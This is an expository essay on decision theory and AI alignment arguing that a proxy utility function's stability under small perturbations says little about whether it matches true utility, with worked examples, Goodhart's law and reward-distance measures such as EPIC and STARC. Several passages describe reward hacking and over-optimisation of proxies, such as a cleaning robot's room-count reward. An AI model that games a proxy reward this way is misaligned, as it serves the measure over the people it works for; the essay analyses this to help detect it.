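# Why stability under small changes to a utility function does not show that it is aligned

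## Proxy utilities, strong optimisation and the perturbation test

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision theorists use these functions to describe what a person or organisation wants, and many AI researchers describe the goals of AI systems in the same way. Nobody can write down everything people want from a hospital, a university or a powerful AI system, so in practice the decision maker maximises a simpler function. The plan that scores highest on that function may be bad by the standards of the people it was meant to serve.

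A natural check is to change the simpler function slightly, work out the best plan again and see whether much changes. If little changes, that does not show that the function was good enough. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### True utility, proxy utility and regret

The *true utility*, V, is the function that ranks outcomes as the people concerned would want them ranked. The *proxy utility*, U, is the function that the decision maker maximises in place of V. Both depend on *attributes*, which are features of an outcome such as cost, safety or comfort.

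A proxy can differ from the true utility in several ways. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, focuses on proxies that cover only some of the attributes that matter, usually the ones that are easy to measure. An *omitted attribute* is one that affects V but is missing from U. Neth also mentions proxies that include all the right attributes but combine them too simply, for example by just adding them up when the true utility gives them different weights. Other proxies track something that nobody values for itself, and are used because people believe it goes along with what they do value.

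A *plan* is whatever the decision maker chooses: an action, a policy, a way of dividing up a budget. Plans rarely have certain results, so each plan p comes with a probability for every outcome o. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by those probabilities:

E_p[U] = Σ P(o | p) · U(o)

An *optimiser* is anything, such as a computer program or a committee, that searches the available plans and picks the one with the highest expected utility. A stronger optimiser searches more plans or searches more cleverly, and so finds plans with higher U.

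*Regret* measures what the choice of a proxy has cost. It is the best expected true utility that any available plan could have achieved, minus the expected true utility of the plan chosen:

regret(p) = max_q E_q[V] − E_p[V]

A proxy is aligned, in the sense that matters here, if the plan that maximises it has little or no regret.

In Neth's example, a research department wants good research but finds that hard to measure, so it maximises its publication count instead. This helps at first. But staff have limited time, and the count doesn't measure significance or originality, so the department ends up sending journals many variations of the same paper. The figures in this table are invented for illustration. U is the number of papers in a year, and V is the score the department would give the year's work if it could judge it perfectly.

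| Plan | Expected U (papers) | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious project | 4 | 55 |
| Present routine | 5 | 20 |
| Steady programme | 10 | 40 |
| Many versions of each paper | 30 | 5 |

The ambitious project has an even chance of success. Success brings 6 papers and a true utility of 100, and failure brings 2 papers and a true utility of 10, so the project averages 4 papers and a true utility of 55. A department that maximises U instead publishes many versions of each paper. Its regret is 55 − 5 = 50.

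If the department moves from its present routine to the steady programme, papers and true utility both go up, but if it goes on to produce 30 papers, true utility collapses. *Over-optimisation* means raising the proxy past the point where true utility begins to fall. Neth calls the same pattern "proxy failure".

The size of a change to a utility function, or of a regret, means something only once someone has fixed the scale. Decision theorists normally treat two utility functions as equivalent if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added. If the department counted in tenths of a paper, it would rank every plan as before, but a bonus of one unit would be worth a tenth of what it was.

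### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

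- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes the system into unusual states, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal.** The intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher who wants pupils to learn more simply alters their grades.
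- **Adversarial.** Other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy.

How much a proxy's error matters depends on the strength of the optimiser. In the simplest regressional case, the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width centred on zero. Among options whose proxy score is 2, the goal averages 1, a shortfall of 1. Among options that score 6, the goal averages 3, a shortfall of 3. Harder selection increases the shortfall even though the proxy hasn't changed.

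In this simple case the goal still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. Extremal effects can be worse. In ordinary years a department's paper count and the quality of its work may well rise together, because able and energetic researchers produce both. Those years give no evidence about what happens at 30 papers, since no department with that staff reached 30 by honest work. A weak optimiser stays near the familiar cases, where the proxy was a fair guide, but a strong one moves far from them, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant regard the problem as especially pressing for artificial intelligence.

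### The test as a procedure

Someone who knows this will want to check their proxy before giving it to a strong optimiser. One such check is the *perturbation test*, which adds a function h to the proxy to see what changes. The function h is called a *perturbation* and is usually multiplied by a small number ε first.

1. Choose a proxy U and a set of plans.
2. Find the plan p that maximises E_p[U].
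3. Choose a perturbation h and form the new function U′ = U + εh.
4. Find the plan p′ that maximises expected U′.
5. Compare the two results: whether p′ is the same plan as p, or a similar one, and whether the expected utility has moved by more than some tolerance.
6. Repeat with other perturbations.

The proxy passes if the differences stay within the tolerance every time. The *tested neighbourhood* of U is the set of utility functions that the perturbations actually reach.

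Suppose the research department runs the test. It tries counting long papers as 1.1 instead of 1, then papers in minor journals as 0.9, then papers with a co-author abroad as 1.1. Here ε is 0.1, and h counts the papers affected, with a minus sign for those in minor journals. None of these changes can move a plan's score by more than 10%, so the plan with many versions of each paper scores between 27 and 33, and its nearest rival, the steady programme, scores between 9 and 11. The department gets the same plan every time, with nearly the same expected utility. The proxy therefore passes the test even though its regret is 50.

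The test is appealing because every step uses U, and nobody has to know V. This is convenient because people resort to a proxy when they cannot write down the true utility. Tests that do involve V require somebody to judge outcomes one at a time, and some outcomes are too remote or too dangerous to try out.

The test also follows sound practice in other fields. An engineer who finds that a design is best when a load is 100 units and hopeless when it is 101 will not build it, since nobody knows the load to within one per cent. Economists likewise distrust a statistical result that disappears when they add one more variable. The numbers in a proxy are often rough guesses, and a plan that depends on the third decimal place of a guess deserves suspicion. A failed test shows that some small change to the proxy, of a kind the tester thought worth trying, makes a large difference to the result.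 It is much less clear what anyone can infer about V from a pass.

### The question in its forum form

AI researchers have discussed a closely related question about the "fragility" of human values. In a 2019 post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace doubted that everything of value would be lost if a description of value differed at all from what is truly good. Whether value is fragile in that sense is a separate dispute, but commenters on the post turned the question into a definite calculation.

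They began with an agent that maximises expected utility, and they perturbed its utility function and nothing else. Everything outside the utility function counted as part of the situation. To replace the agent with a milder optimiser, or to release it into a different society, was to change the situation, and did not count as a perturbation. With f for the original function and f′ for the perturbed one, the calculation has three steps:

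1. Find the highest expected f that any plan achieves, max_p E_p[f].
2. Let the agent maximise f′ instead, and call its choice p′.
3. Score that choice by the original function, and ask whether E_p′[f] is close to the maximum from the first step.

The answer depends on which perturbations are allowed, so the commenters asked what set of perturbations, or what measure of distance between f and f′, would ensure that the two values stay close. One commenter suggested leaving out plans and asking which states of the world maximise each function, with constraints to specify which states the agent can reach.

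The same commenter offered a toy model that approximates f around its best state by a quadratic surface, like a hilltop that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. A perturbation that moves the agent's choice a short way lowers f only slightly if the constraints confine the agent to the flat directions, but much more if they leave a steep direction open and the choice moves along it. The commenter warned that the model had many problems, and another participant was undecided whether there were good theorems to find in this area.

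*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short statement of a research problem, has the same structure. The problem involves slightly changing an accurate description of people's values, strongly optimising the world for the changed version, and judging the result by the original values. The paper also accepts that small changes usually have small effects.

The perturbation test resembles this calculation but puts a different function in the place of f. In the forum question, f is the true utility and f′ is the flawed copy that the agent maximises. The final score is measured by true utility, so the gap between the two values is exactly the regret. In practice, a tester doesn't have the true utility V, so she uses the proxy U as f and perturbed copies of U as f′. If the copies lead to plans that score well by U, she has learned that slightly altered versions of U are good substitutes for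 U, but not whether U is a good substitute for V, which is what she wanted to know.

### The inference from a pass to alignment

The reasoning that leads from a successful test to confidence in the plan has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Results are stable near the proxy. Small perturbations of U leave the best plan, or its expected utility, almost unchanged.
2. The true utility is near the proxy. V lies within the tested neighbourhood of U, or close to it.
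3. So the plan that maximises U is nearly best in truth, and its regret is small.

This argument is reasonable, because if V is close to U at every outcome, a simple error bound keeps the regret small. To *certify* a plan means to establish, under stated assumptions, that its regret stays below a stated bound. Someone with good evidence that V was close to U would have much of what they need to do this.

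The test supplies only the first premise. The second is easy to assume without noticing, because people who run the test tend to think of its perturbations as the mistakes they might have made. They then take the true utility V to be the proxy with a small correction, of the kind the test has already tried. The test does not establish this assumption about where V lies, and in the department's case it is false. The department tried corrections to how it counted papers, but its mistake was to leave out whether the papers were worth reading.

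Running the test more times cannot fix this as long as V plays no part in choosing the perturbations or judging the results. The result depends on the proxy, the perturbations, the available plans with their probabilities, and the tolerance. Suppose a second office has the same plans and the same proxy, but its only aim is to publish as many short bulletins as possible. The count is that office's true utility, so the 30-paper plan has zero regret for it, compared with 50 for the research department. If both offices run the test with the same perturbations, they will get identical results.

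## What exactly the test holds stable

A tester who finds that "little changed" could mean four different things. With p again the best plan under the proxy U, and p′ the best under the perturbed proxy U′, she can compare:

- *The score of the old plan.* She keeps p and scores it with both functions, as E_p[U] and E_p[U′].
- *The best score.* She compares the highest expected U that any plan achieves with the highest expected U′.
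- *The choice.* She asks whether p′ is the same plan as p.
- *The true result.* She compares the expected true utility of the two plans, E_p[V] and E_p′[V].

Only the true result bears directly on alignment, and it is the only one that she cannot work out from the proxy.

### How the four come apart

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Plan | Proxy U | True utility V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
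| B | 9.9 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

The optimiser picks A, which is the worst plan by true utility. The next table shows the effect of several changes to the proxy.

| Change to the proxy | Score of plan A | Best score | Choice | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.2 to B | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10.1 | A → B | 0 → 10 |
| Take 0.2 from A | 10 → 9.8 | 10 → 9.9 | A → B | 0 → 10 |
| Add 3 to every plan | 10 → 13 | 10 → 13 | A → A | 0 → 0 |
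| Start with B at 5, then add 0.2 to B | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | A → A | 0 → 0 |

Adding 0.2 to B changes the best score by 1%, but it switches the plan and raises true utility from the lowest available value to the highest. If A were truly worth 10 and B 0, the same small change in the scores would come with a fall in true utility from 10 to 0. Adding 3 to every plan changes both scores by 30% but doesn't affect the outcome. When B starts at 5, nothing in the row changes, and the optimiser still picks the worst plan.

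Two plans can have close scores under the function used in the calculation and still differ widely in true utility, so switching between them can do harm. People often think such a switch is harmless. For example, *A decision-theoretic approach to reliable message delivery*, a paper on computer networks, predicts that outside a small region of doubt, perturbing the probabilities and utilities will not change the decision, and that where the decision does change, both options will have roughly equal expected utility. That is true of A and B under the perturbed proxy, where they score 10 and 10.1, but their true utilities differ by 10.

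Medical researchers use *sensitivity analysis*, the study of how a result responds to changes in its inputs, to check decisions about treatment. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object that the usual measures track how likely the decision is to change and ignore how much the payoff changes with it. They prefer to measure how much better the decision maker would do, on average, if she learned the uncertain number before choosing. Suppose A scores 10 and B is equally likely to score 9.7 or 10.1. Learning B's score would change the decision half the time, but would raise the average score only from 10 to 10.05. This measure improves on counting switches if the scores are the real payoffs. If they are proxy scores, the 0.05 gain gives no information about the 10 units of true utility at stake.

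A stable choice can also mislead because it may depend on which options are available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states. It has correctly learned which state the user likes best, but it has the other two in the wrong order. While the best state is reachable, the agent goes there, just as it would with the correct ranking, and looks reliable. If that state becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the one the user likes least.

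One definition of stability from statistics comes closer to the true result. In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) start from a loss function, which is like a utility function with the sign reversed, and an opinion, which is a probability distribution over the unknown facts. They consider two altered versions of the problem. Someone picks a decision that is nearly optimal under one version, and its loss is then measured under the other. The problem is strongly stable if the avoidable part of that loss shrinks to zero as both versions approach the original.

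Here one function is used to make the choice and another to judge it, as with a proxy and a true utility. The definition is useful only to someone who knows that the two functions are close, and even then stability can fail. Kadane and Chuang show that squared error is unstable whatever the opinion when the unknown quantity can be any real number. For example, someone who is certain that a quantity is 0 will estimate 0. If there is in fact a one-in-a-million chance that it is a million, the best estimate under squared error is the average, 1, and estimating 0 adds 1 to the expected loss. With a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion, the probabilities are closer to certainty of 0, but the avoidable loss is still 1. Bounded losses limit this effect, and Kadane and Chuang prove that they are stable if they also vary continuously in a suitable sense.

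### The problem of scale

Multiplying a utility function by a positive factor or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents, so Han (2009), in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*, finds it more convenient to treat a utility as a class of equivalent functions. The perturbations h and h + 100 express the same preferences, because U + h and U + h + 100 rank every plan the same way. But adding h + 100 leaves each plan's expected utility 100 higher than adding h does.

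A tester can also use a constant to make a change in score disappear. However large the perturbation h is, she can subtract the constant E_p[h] from it, and the old plan's score will not change. Subtracting a different constant keeps the best score unchanged instead. Percentage changes also depend on the constant. The rise from 10 to 10.1 is 1%, but if she first adds 990 to every score, it becomes a rise from 1,000 to 1,000.1, or 0.01%. If she subtracts 9 instead, the rise is from 1 to 1.1, or 10%.

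So the tester has to *normalise* the functions by choosing a zero and a unit, and each of the usual ways to do this hides something.

The tester could give the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1. But a catastrophe that no available plan risks may then stretch the scale so far that the differences between available plans look negligible. She can avoid this by using the best and worst available plans instead, but then one absurd plan has the same effect. If scores range from 0 to 10 and plans A and B differ by 0.1, the difference is 1% of the range. Adding a plan that scores −990 shrinks it to 0.01%, though the choice between A and B has not changed. If she rescales U and U′ separately, the best plan under each function scores 1 by definition, so no perturbation can change the best score.

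Another common unit is the standard deviation of the scores over a sample of outcomes. An outcome missing from the sample doesn't affect this unit, however good or bad the outcome is.

Finally, she could pick two familiar outcomes as anchors. The research department could assign 0 to its present routine and 1 to the steady programme, both on the proxy scale, which is based on papers, and on the true utility scale. The two scales then agree at the anchors, but the plan to publish many versions of each paper gets 5 on the proxy scale and −0.75 on the true one.

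### Ways to call a perturbation small

The tester must also decide what counts as a slight change to a utility function. If there are finitely many outcomes, she can write the function as a vector, a list with one number for each outcome. Four measures of the change from U to U′ are in common use:

- *Largest error* (the sup norm): the greatest value of |U′(o) − U(o)| over all outcomes o.
- *Average error*: Σ D(o) · |U′(o) − U(o)|, where D is some chosen probability distribution over outcomes.
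- *Angle*: the angle between the two vectors, whose cosine is U·U′ / (‖U‖ ‖U′‖). Here ‖U‖ is the length of the vector, and subtracting each function's average first removes any added constant.
- *Change of weights*: if U is a weighted sum of attributes, the greatest change in any weight.

Different measures of the size of a change to a utility function can give very different results. Suppose half of 10,000 outcomes score 1 and the other half score −1, and a perturbation adds 10 to one outcome that scored 1. If every outcome is equally likely, the average error is 0.001, and the angle between the original and altered utility functions, treated as vectors, is about 6 degrees. But the largest error is 10, and an optimiser that can bring about the altered outcome can now score 11, when before it could score at most 1.

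The size of a change to a weight also depends on the attribute's units. If an attribute is a distance of up to 10,000 metres, changing its weight by 0.001 per metre can change a score by as much as 10. If the distance is measured in kilometres, the same change to the function changes the weight by 1 per kilometre.

Where the change falls also matters. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, describes a robot whose proxy gives one point for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never scores the worse of two sets of rooms higher. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy still scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. Raising the kitchen's value from 2 to 2.4 doesn't cause this error, but raising it from 2.4 to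 2.6 does, although the second change is half as large.

If the error has length at most b and the original vector has a greater length L, the sine of the angle between the original and altered vectors is at most b/L. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives this bound for gradients, the vectors that guide the training of an AI system, and the same geometry applies here. For example, an error of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by less than 6 degrees. Once b exceeds L, some permitted errors reverse the vector's direction. *Dual-Frontier* also notes that a discrepancy measured on a sample does not limit the largest error, so that limit must be established separately.

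### EPIC, STARC and distances between rewards

Researchers in *reinforcement learning* have studied these distances closely, because they often learn a reward function from data and want to know how far it is from the right one. In this setting, an agent moves through a series of states and receives a reward at each step. Its plan is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. Expected utility is replaced by the expected total reward, with each step's reward discounted by a further factor of γ.

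*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) considers a single choice between two actions whose rewards each lie between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the pairs (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8) express the same preference although they are far apart, while (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) express opposite preferences although they almost coincide. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of "nearby" rewards with room to move in every direction always contains different rewards that rank all policies identically. Part of a random perturbation therefore usually changes the reward without changing how it ranks policies, which makes a perturbation test look more demanding than it is. Liu and colleagues remove this redundancy by keeping one reward from each group of equivalent rewards.

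When the agent takes many steps, harmless changes are harder to spot. Let Φ be any bounded function that gives a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This is *potential shaping*. Over an endless path with γ below 1, the additions cancel one another in a chain:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state s₀, which the agent does not control. Even if every reward has changed, the difference in return between any two policies stays the same.

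Gleave and colleagues designed *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that is zero between reward functions that differ only by shaping and a positive factor. EPIC first converts each function to a standard form without the shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of *transitions*, or moves from one state to another. Correlation does not depend on positive factors or added constants. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exact opposites. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it can be zero between different functions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this as ideal for recognising equivalent rewards.

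EPIC can also assign different values to rewards that lead to the same choice. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards with the same best route in a small grid world and found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them. If the agent may slip, the best routes differ, because under one of the rewards it becomes better to accept a penalty of 1 than to risk the cliff's penalty of 4.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that an agent which optimises one reward function R′ instead of another, R, has a regret under R of at most

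16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance between them and ‖R‖₂ is the length of R as a vector. K is large if the distribution behind the distance rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies make. A small distance measured in the wrong places therefore guarantees little, and one reward that they built to expose this was 0.00005 from the truth under one distribution and 0.397 under another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values are inaccurate.

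Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to using the length ‖R‖₂ as the unit in this bound. ‖R‖₂ can be large even when the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny, for instance when the agent collects most of its reward whatever it does. An agent could then lose nearly all the reward that depended on its behaviour, and the loss would still be small relative to ‖R‖₂. *STARC* instead measures regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

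*STARC* distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) compare two reward functions after removing shaping and any shift of reward among possible next states that leaves the average the same. They then divide each function by its size and measure how far apart the results are. A STARC distance d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. Suppose the agent moves to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly as its old one. The most true reward it can lose lies between two fixed multiples of d times the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. Up to constant factors, d is the angle between the two rewards after shaping and these shifts are removed.

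The choice of unit also matters in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC correlated with regret at 0.778, and a STARC distance built from the same kind of norm correlated at 0.856. When they kept EPIC's standard form but switched to units and distances based on the largest entry, the correlation fell to 0.052. Estimates from samples can also be rough. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance was about 0.9 for a pair of equivalent rewards and 1.7 for a pair of exact opposites. These estimates ranked the two pairs correctly but were inaccurate as distances.

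Later distances also miss some differences between rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) examines one that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies, and another that can leave out rewards in situations no policy reaches. Both are reasonable as long as the environment doesn't change. But the first would be zero for Gleave's two rankings of three states until the best state became unreachable.

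A STARC distance between U and V would answer much of the question that the perturbation test leaves open, but calculating it requires both functions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances for datasets that contain the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues accept that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods, reasoning that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be correct. Such a cluster is some evidence of correctness if the methods make independent mistakes, but models that share a mistake will also cluster. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure based on how people rank possible courses of behaviour. This measure is unaffected by shaping or positive rescaling, and nobody has to write down V to use it,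 but it requires judgements about outcomes, which perturbing U cannot supply.

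## Why almost any utility function passes

The tester has to work with U, so she can learn something about alignment from the perturbation test only if misaligned proxies tend to fail it. Most of them pass, and so do most aligned ones, because averaging and maximising both limit how much a small change to the utility function can affect a score.

### Limits on how far a score can move

Suppose the largest error between U and the perturbed proxy U′ is e, so that the two functions differ by at most e at every outcome. The expected utility of a plan p then changes by

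E_p[U′] − E_p[U] = Σ P(o | p) · (U′(o) − U(o))

The right-hand side is an average of numbers between −e and e, so no plan's score can change by more than e.

The same limit holds for the best score. Let p be the best plan under U and p′ the best under U′. Under U′, p′ scores at least as well as p, so

E_p[U] − E_p′[U′] ≤ E_p[U] − E_p[U′] ≤ e

The same argument with U and U′ exchanged shows that the best score cannot rise by more than e either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this proof with the remark that maximising "cannot amplify a disagreement". In its example, two actions score 3 and 5 under one function, and 4.5 and 4 under another. The functions differ by up to 1.5 and the best action changes from the second to the first, but the best score only falls from 5 to 4.5.

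Neither proof depends on what U rewards, so the limit is the same whether U counts good papers, counts misprints or is a table of random numbers. If the tester uses perturbations of at most 0.1 and tolerates changes of 0.1 in the score, she can know before she starts that every proxy will pass.

Scores often move by much less than e. Suppose a perturbation lowers the utility of a single outcome by 1,000, and the best plan leads to that outcome with probability one in a million. The plan's score falls by 0.001, and the best score can't fall by more than that, because the plan is still available. Maximising also limits the fall in the best score when a perturbation lowers the best plan's score by the full amount. If plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 9.9, taking 100 from A's score lowers the best score by only 0.1, because the optimiser switches to B.

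An agent that acts over many steps collects a reward at each one, so small changes can add up. If no reward changes by more than e, the discounted total changes by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, which is a hundred times the change in a single reward. But if each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and 100, so a change of 0.01 in one reward and a change of 1 in the total are each 1% of their range. If the tester scores policies by their average reward per step, as *Bounding Goodhart's Law* does, the limit is e.

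Adding 0.01 to every reward is enough to reach the limit of 1 but, like any added constant, doesn't change how the policies rank.

### A clear lead protects the choice

A tester who watches the choice of plan, and not the score, needs to know the *margin* D, which is the gap in expected U between the best plan and the next best. The best plan stays best under every perturbation whose largest error e is below D/2. At worst, the perturbation takes e from the best plan p and gives e to a rival q, so

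E_p[U′] − E_q[U′] ≥ (E_p[U] − e) − (E_q[U] + e) ≥ D − 2e

which is positive whenever e is less than D/2.

In the research department, the plan with many versions of each paper scores 30 papers and the steady programme scores 10, so the gap D is 20. The department will choose the same plan under any change that moves each plan's score by less than 10. The changes it tried moved no score by more than 3, so none of them could have altered its choice.

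Decision analysts have applied the same idea to probabilities. *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors* examines a method for finding how far a decision maker who is unsure of her probability estimates must change them before a different option becomes best. Like D/2, this distance measures how much error is possible without changing the choice. It is useful to someone who has an independent idea of how large her errors are.

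### The exact opposite of the true utility

A proxy can have a comfortable margin and be as wrong as possible. The values in this table are invented.

| Plan | True utility V | Proxy U |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Plan 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Plan 4 | 10 | 0 |

Here U = 10 − V, so the proxy ranks the plans in reverse order. An optimiser that maximises U picks plan 1, with a regret of 10, the highest possible. An optimiser that maximises V picks plan 4, with no regret. The margin is 10 − 9 = 1 in both cases, so no perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes either choice.

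Larger perturbations don't distinguish the two functions either if the tester chooses them without considering what the plans do. Suppose she adds an independent random amount to each plan's score, drawn from the same distribution for every plan. U and V assign the same four scores, so they have the same chance of passing.

The margins are equal because the two worst plans are as far apart in true utility as the two best. If plan 2 had a true utility of 5, its proxy value would also be 5. The true utility would still have a margin of 1, but its opposite would have a margin of 5 and would withstand perturbations five times as large as the true utility could.

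The tester might even stumble on the exact correction, h = V − U, and still see no change in the choice. The perturbed proxy is then

U + ε(V − U) = (1 − 2ε)U + 10ε

As long as ε is below 0.5, the changed utility function is U times a positive number, plus a constant, so it ranks the plans in the same order as U. With ε = 0.4, plan 1 scores 6 and plan 4 scores 4. The optimiser keeps choosing the worst plan until the tester has moved the function halfway from the proxy to the true utility.

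### The envelope theorem

The limit e is a worst case. The *envelope theorem*, a standard result in economics, gives the actual rate at which the best score changes when the perturbation is very small. Write M(ε) for the best score when the proxy is U + εh:

M(ε) = max_q E_q[U + εh]

If p is the best plan at ε = 0 and M has a slope there, that slope is

M′(0) = E_p[h]

In words, the best score changes at a rate equal to the expected value of the perturbation under the current best plan.

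With p fixed, the plan's score is a straight line in ε with slope E_p[h]. The curve M never goes below this line, because p is always available, and it meets the line at ε = 0, where p is best. If M crossed the line at an angle, it would go below the line on one side, so the two have the same slope there.

Economists often explain the result by splitting the change in the best score into two parts. The direct effect is what the perturbation does to the score of the current choice, and the indirect effect comes from the change in the choice. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, explains that the indirect effect vanishes at an optimum, because a small move away from the best choice barely lowers a smooth score. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, show that the formula doesn't require this smoothness and holds for any set of choices, wherever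 the best score is differentiable in ε. Danskin's theorem covers the case where several plans are tied for best at ε = 0. As ε increases from zero, the best score initially changes at a rate equal to the highest value of E_q[h] among those plans.

Suppose a plan is a dial setting x, and the proxy is U = 10 − x², which is highest at x = 0. The tester adds εh to U, with h = x and ε = 0.1. The best setting moves to 0.05, and the best score rises from 10 to 10.0025. The slope of the best score with respect to ε is zero at ε = 0, because h is zero at the original best setting. But if true utility falls by 100 for each unit increase in x, the move to 0.05 lowers it by 5, which is 2,000 times the change in the best score.

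The formula also shows that the slope depends on h only at outcomes the current plan may produce, weighted by their probability. Gleave and colleagues prove a related bound for an agent that acts over many steps. After they remove any potential shaping, a policy's total reward can change only as much as the rewards change on the moves the policy makes. The perturbation could reverse the value of every other situation without affecting that policy's score. If h is an attribute that the proxy neglects, the slope is the attribute's expected level under the current plan, whether or not anyone would want that level.

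An example from Sinander shows that the envelope formula cannot separate good choices from bad ones. Someone chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and receives x times t, where t is a positive number she doesn't control. Always choosing 1 is best, and her payoff then grows at rate 1 as t increases. Always choosing 0 is worst, and her payoff stays at 0. Both rules satisfy the formula, because both payoffs change at rate x.

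### The weight of a pass as evidence

How far a pass should raise someone's confidence depends on how often misaligned proxies pass. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 99% of aligned proxies and 97% of misaligned ones pass, and that the tester begins by thinking her proxy equally likely to be either. By Bayes' rule,

P(aligned | pass) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.5) ≈ 0.505

The pass raises her confidence that the proxy is good from 50% to about 50.5%. If only 20% of misaligned proxies passed, the same result would raise it to about 83%. She therefore needs to know how often misaligned proxies pass, not just that good ones nearly always do.

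The passes are far from independent evidence. Once she knows the margin D, she can predict that the choice will survive every perturbation smaller than D/2, so testing more of these gives her no new evidence. Even if the passes were independent, at these rates she would need about 145 in a row to reach 95%.

With the same figures, a failure would be much stronger evidence. Misaligned proxies would fail 3% of the time and aligned ones 1%, so a failure would lower her confidence from 50% to 25%. But that three-to-one ratio is an assumption, and the reasons why proxies fail give it little support.

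### Proxies that fail

A proxy can fail the stability test because two plans nearly tie or because its scores have no upper limit, but neither reason has much to do with whether the proxy is aligned.

A tiny perturbation can change the choice when the margin is also tiny. The next table uses invented values to show what happens when the tester adds 0.2 to plan B's proxy score.

| Proxy | U of A and B | V of A and B | Choice | Regret |
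|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, clear lead | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 | A → A | 0 → 0 |
| Aligned, near-tie | 10 and 9.9 | 10 and 9.9 | A → B | 0 → 0.1 |
| Misaligned, clear lead | 10 and 5 | 5 and 10 | A → A | 5 → 5 |
| Misaligned, near-tie | 10 and 9.9 | 0 and 10 | A → B | 10 → 0 |

The aligned proxy with a near-tie fails the stability test even though its regret never exceeds 0.1, while the misaligned proxy with a clear lead passes despite a regret of 5.

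Near-ties also depend on how finely the tester divides the plans. If the research department listed a plan to publish 29 versions of its papers next to the plan for 30, the margin would drop from 20 to 1, with no change in what the proxy rewards. An optimiser with millions of plans to choose from will nearly always find two with almost equal scores. The tester can treat similar plans as the same, but then she has to decide which differences matter, and the proxy may be wrong about which ones do.

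When scores have no upper limit, a small change in weight can move them by any amount. Suppose a charity's true utility is the number of people it helps, and its proxy is the same number. Its best plan helps a million people. Raising the weight of each person from 1 to 1.01 moves the best score by 10,000, which would fail a tolerance of 100, even though the proxy is perfect and the charity's choice doesn't change. If the charity replaces the count n with n / (1 + n), all scores fall below 1, and plans whose results are certain keep their ranking. Raising the weight on n by 1% now moves the best score by about 0.00000001, so the proxy passes easily.

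Kadane and Chuang's first theorem on stable decision problems is that small, uniform changes to the loss function never affect whether a problem is stable. If the problem is stable when only the opinion varies, it is still stable when the loss function varies too. This is again because a change of at most e at every point moves the expected loss of each decision by at most e.

Any instability must therefore involve changes in the person's opinion. Kadane and Chuang give the example of a person choosing between two decisions, where the better one depends on whether some quantity exceeds a limit. The problem can be unstable if she assigns positive probability to the quantity being exactly at the limit, because a tiny change in her opinion can then move all of that probability to the other side. If she spreads her probability smoothly around the limit, the problem is stable, however bad each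 kind of mistake would be.

Absolute error, the distance between an estimate and the truth, is stable under any opinion that gives the estimated number a finite expected value, even if that number can take any value. Squared error is not stable under the same conditions, so someone whose true loss is squared error could adopt absolute error and have a stable proxy for an unstable loss. If the number must lie in a fixed finite range, squared error becomes stable too, but it is no more or less correct than before.

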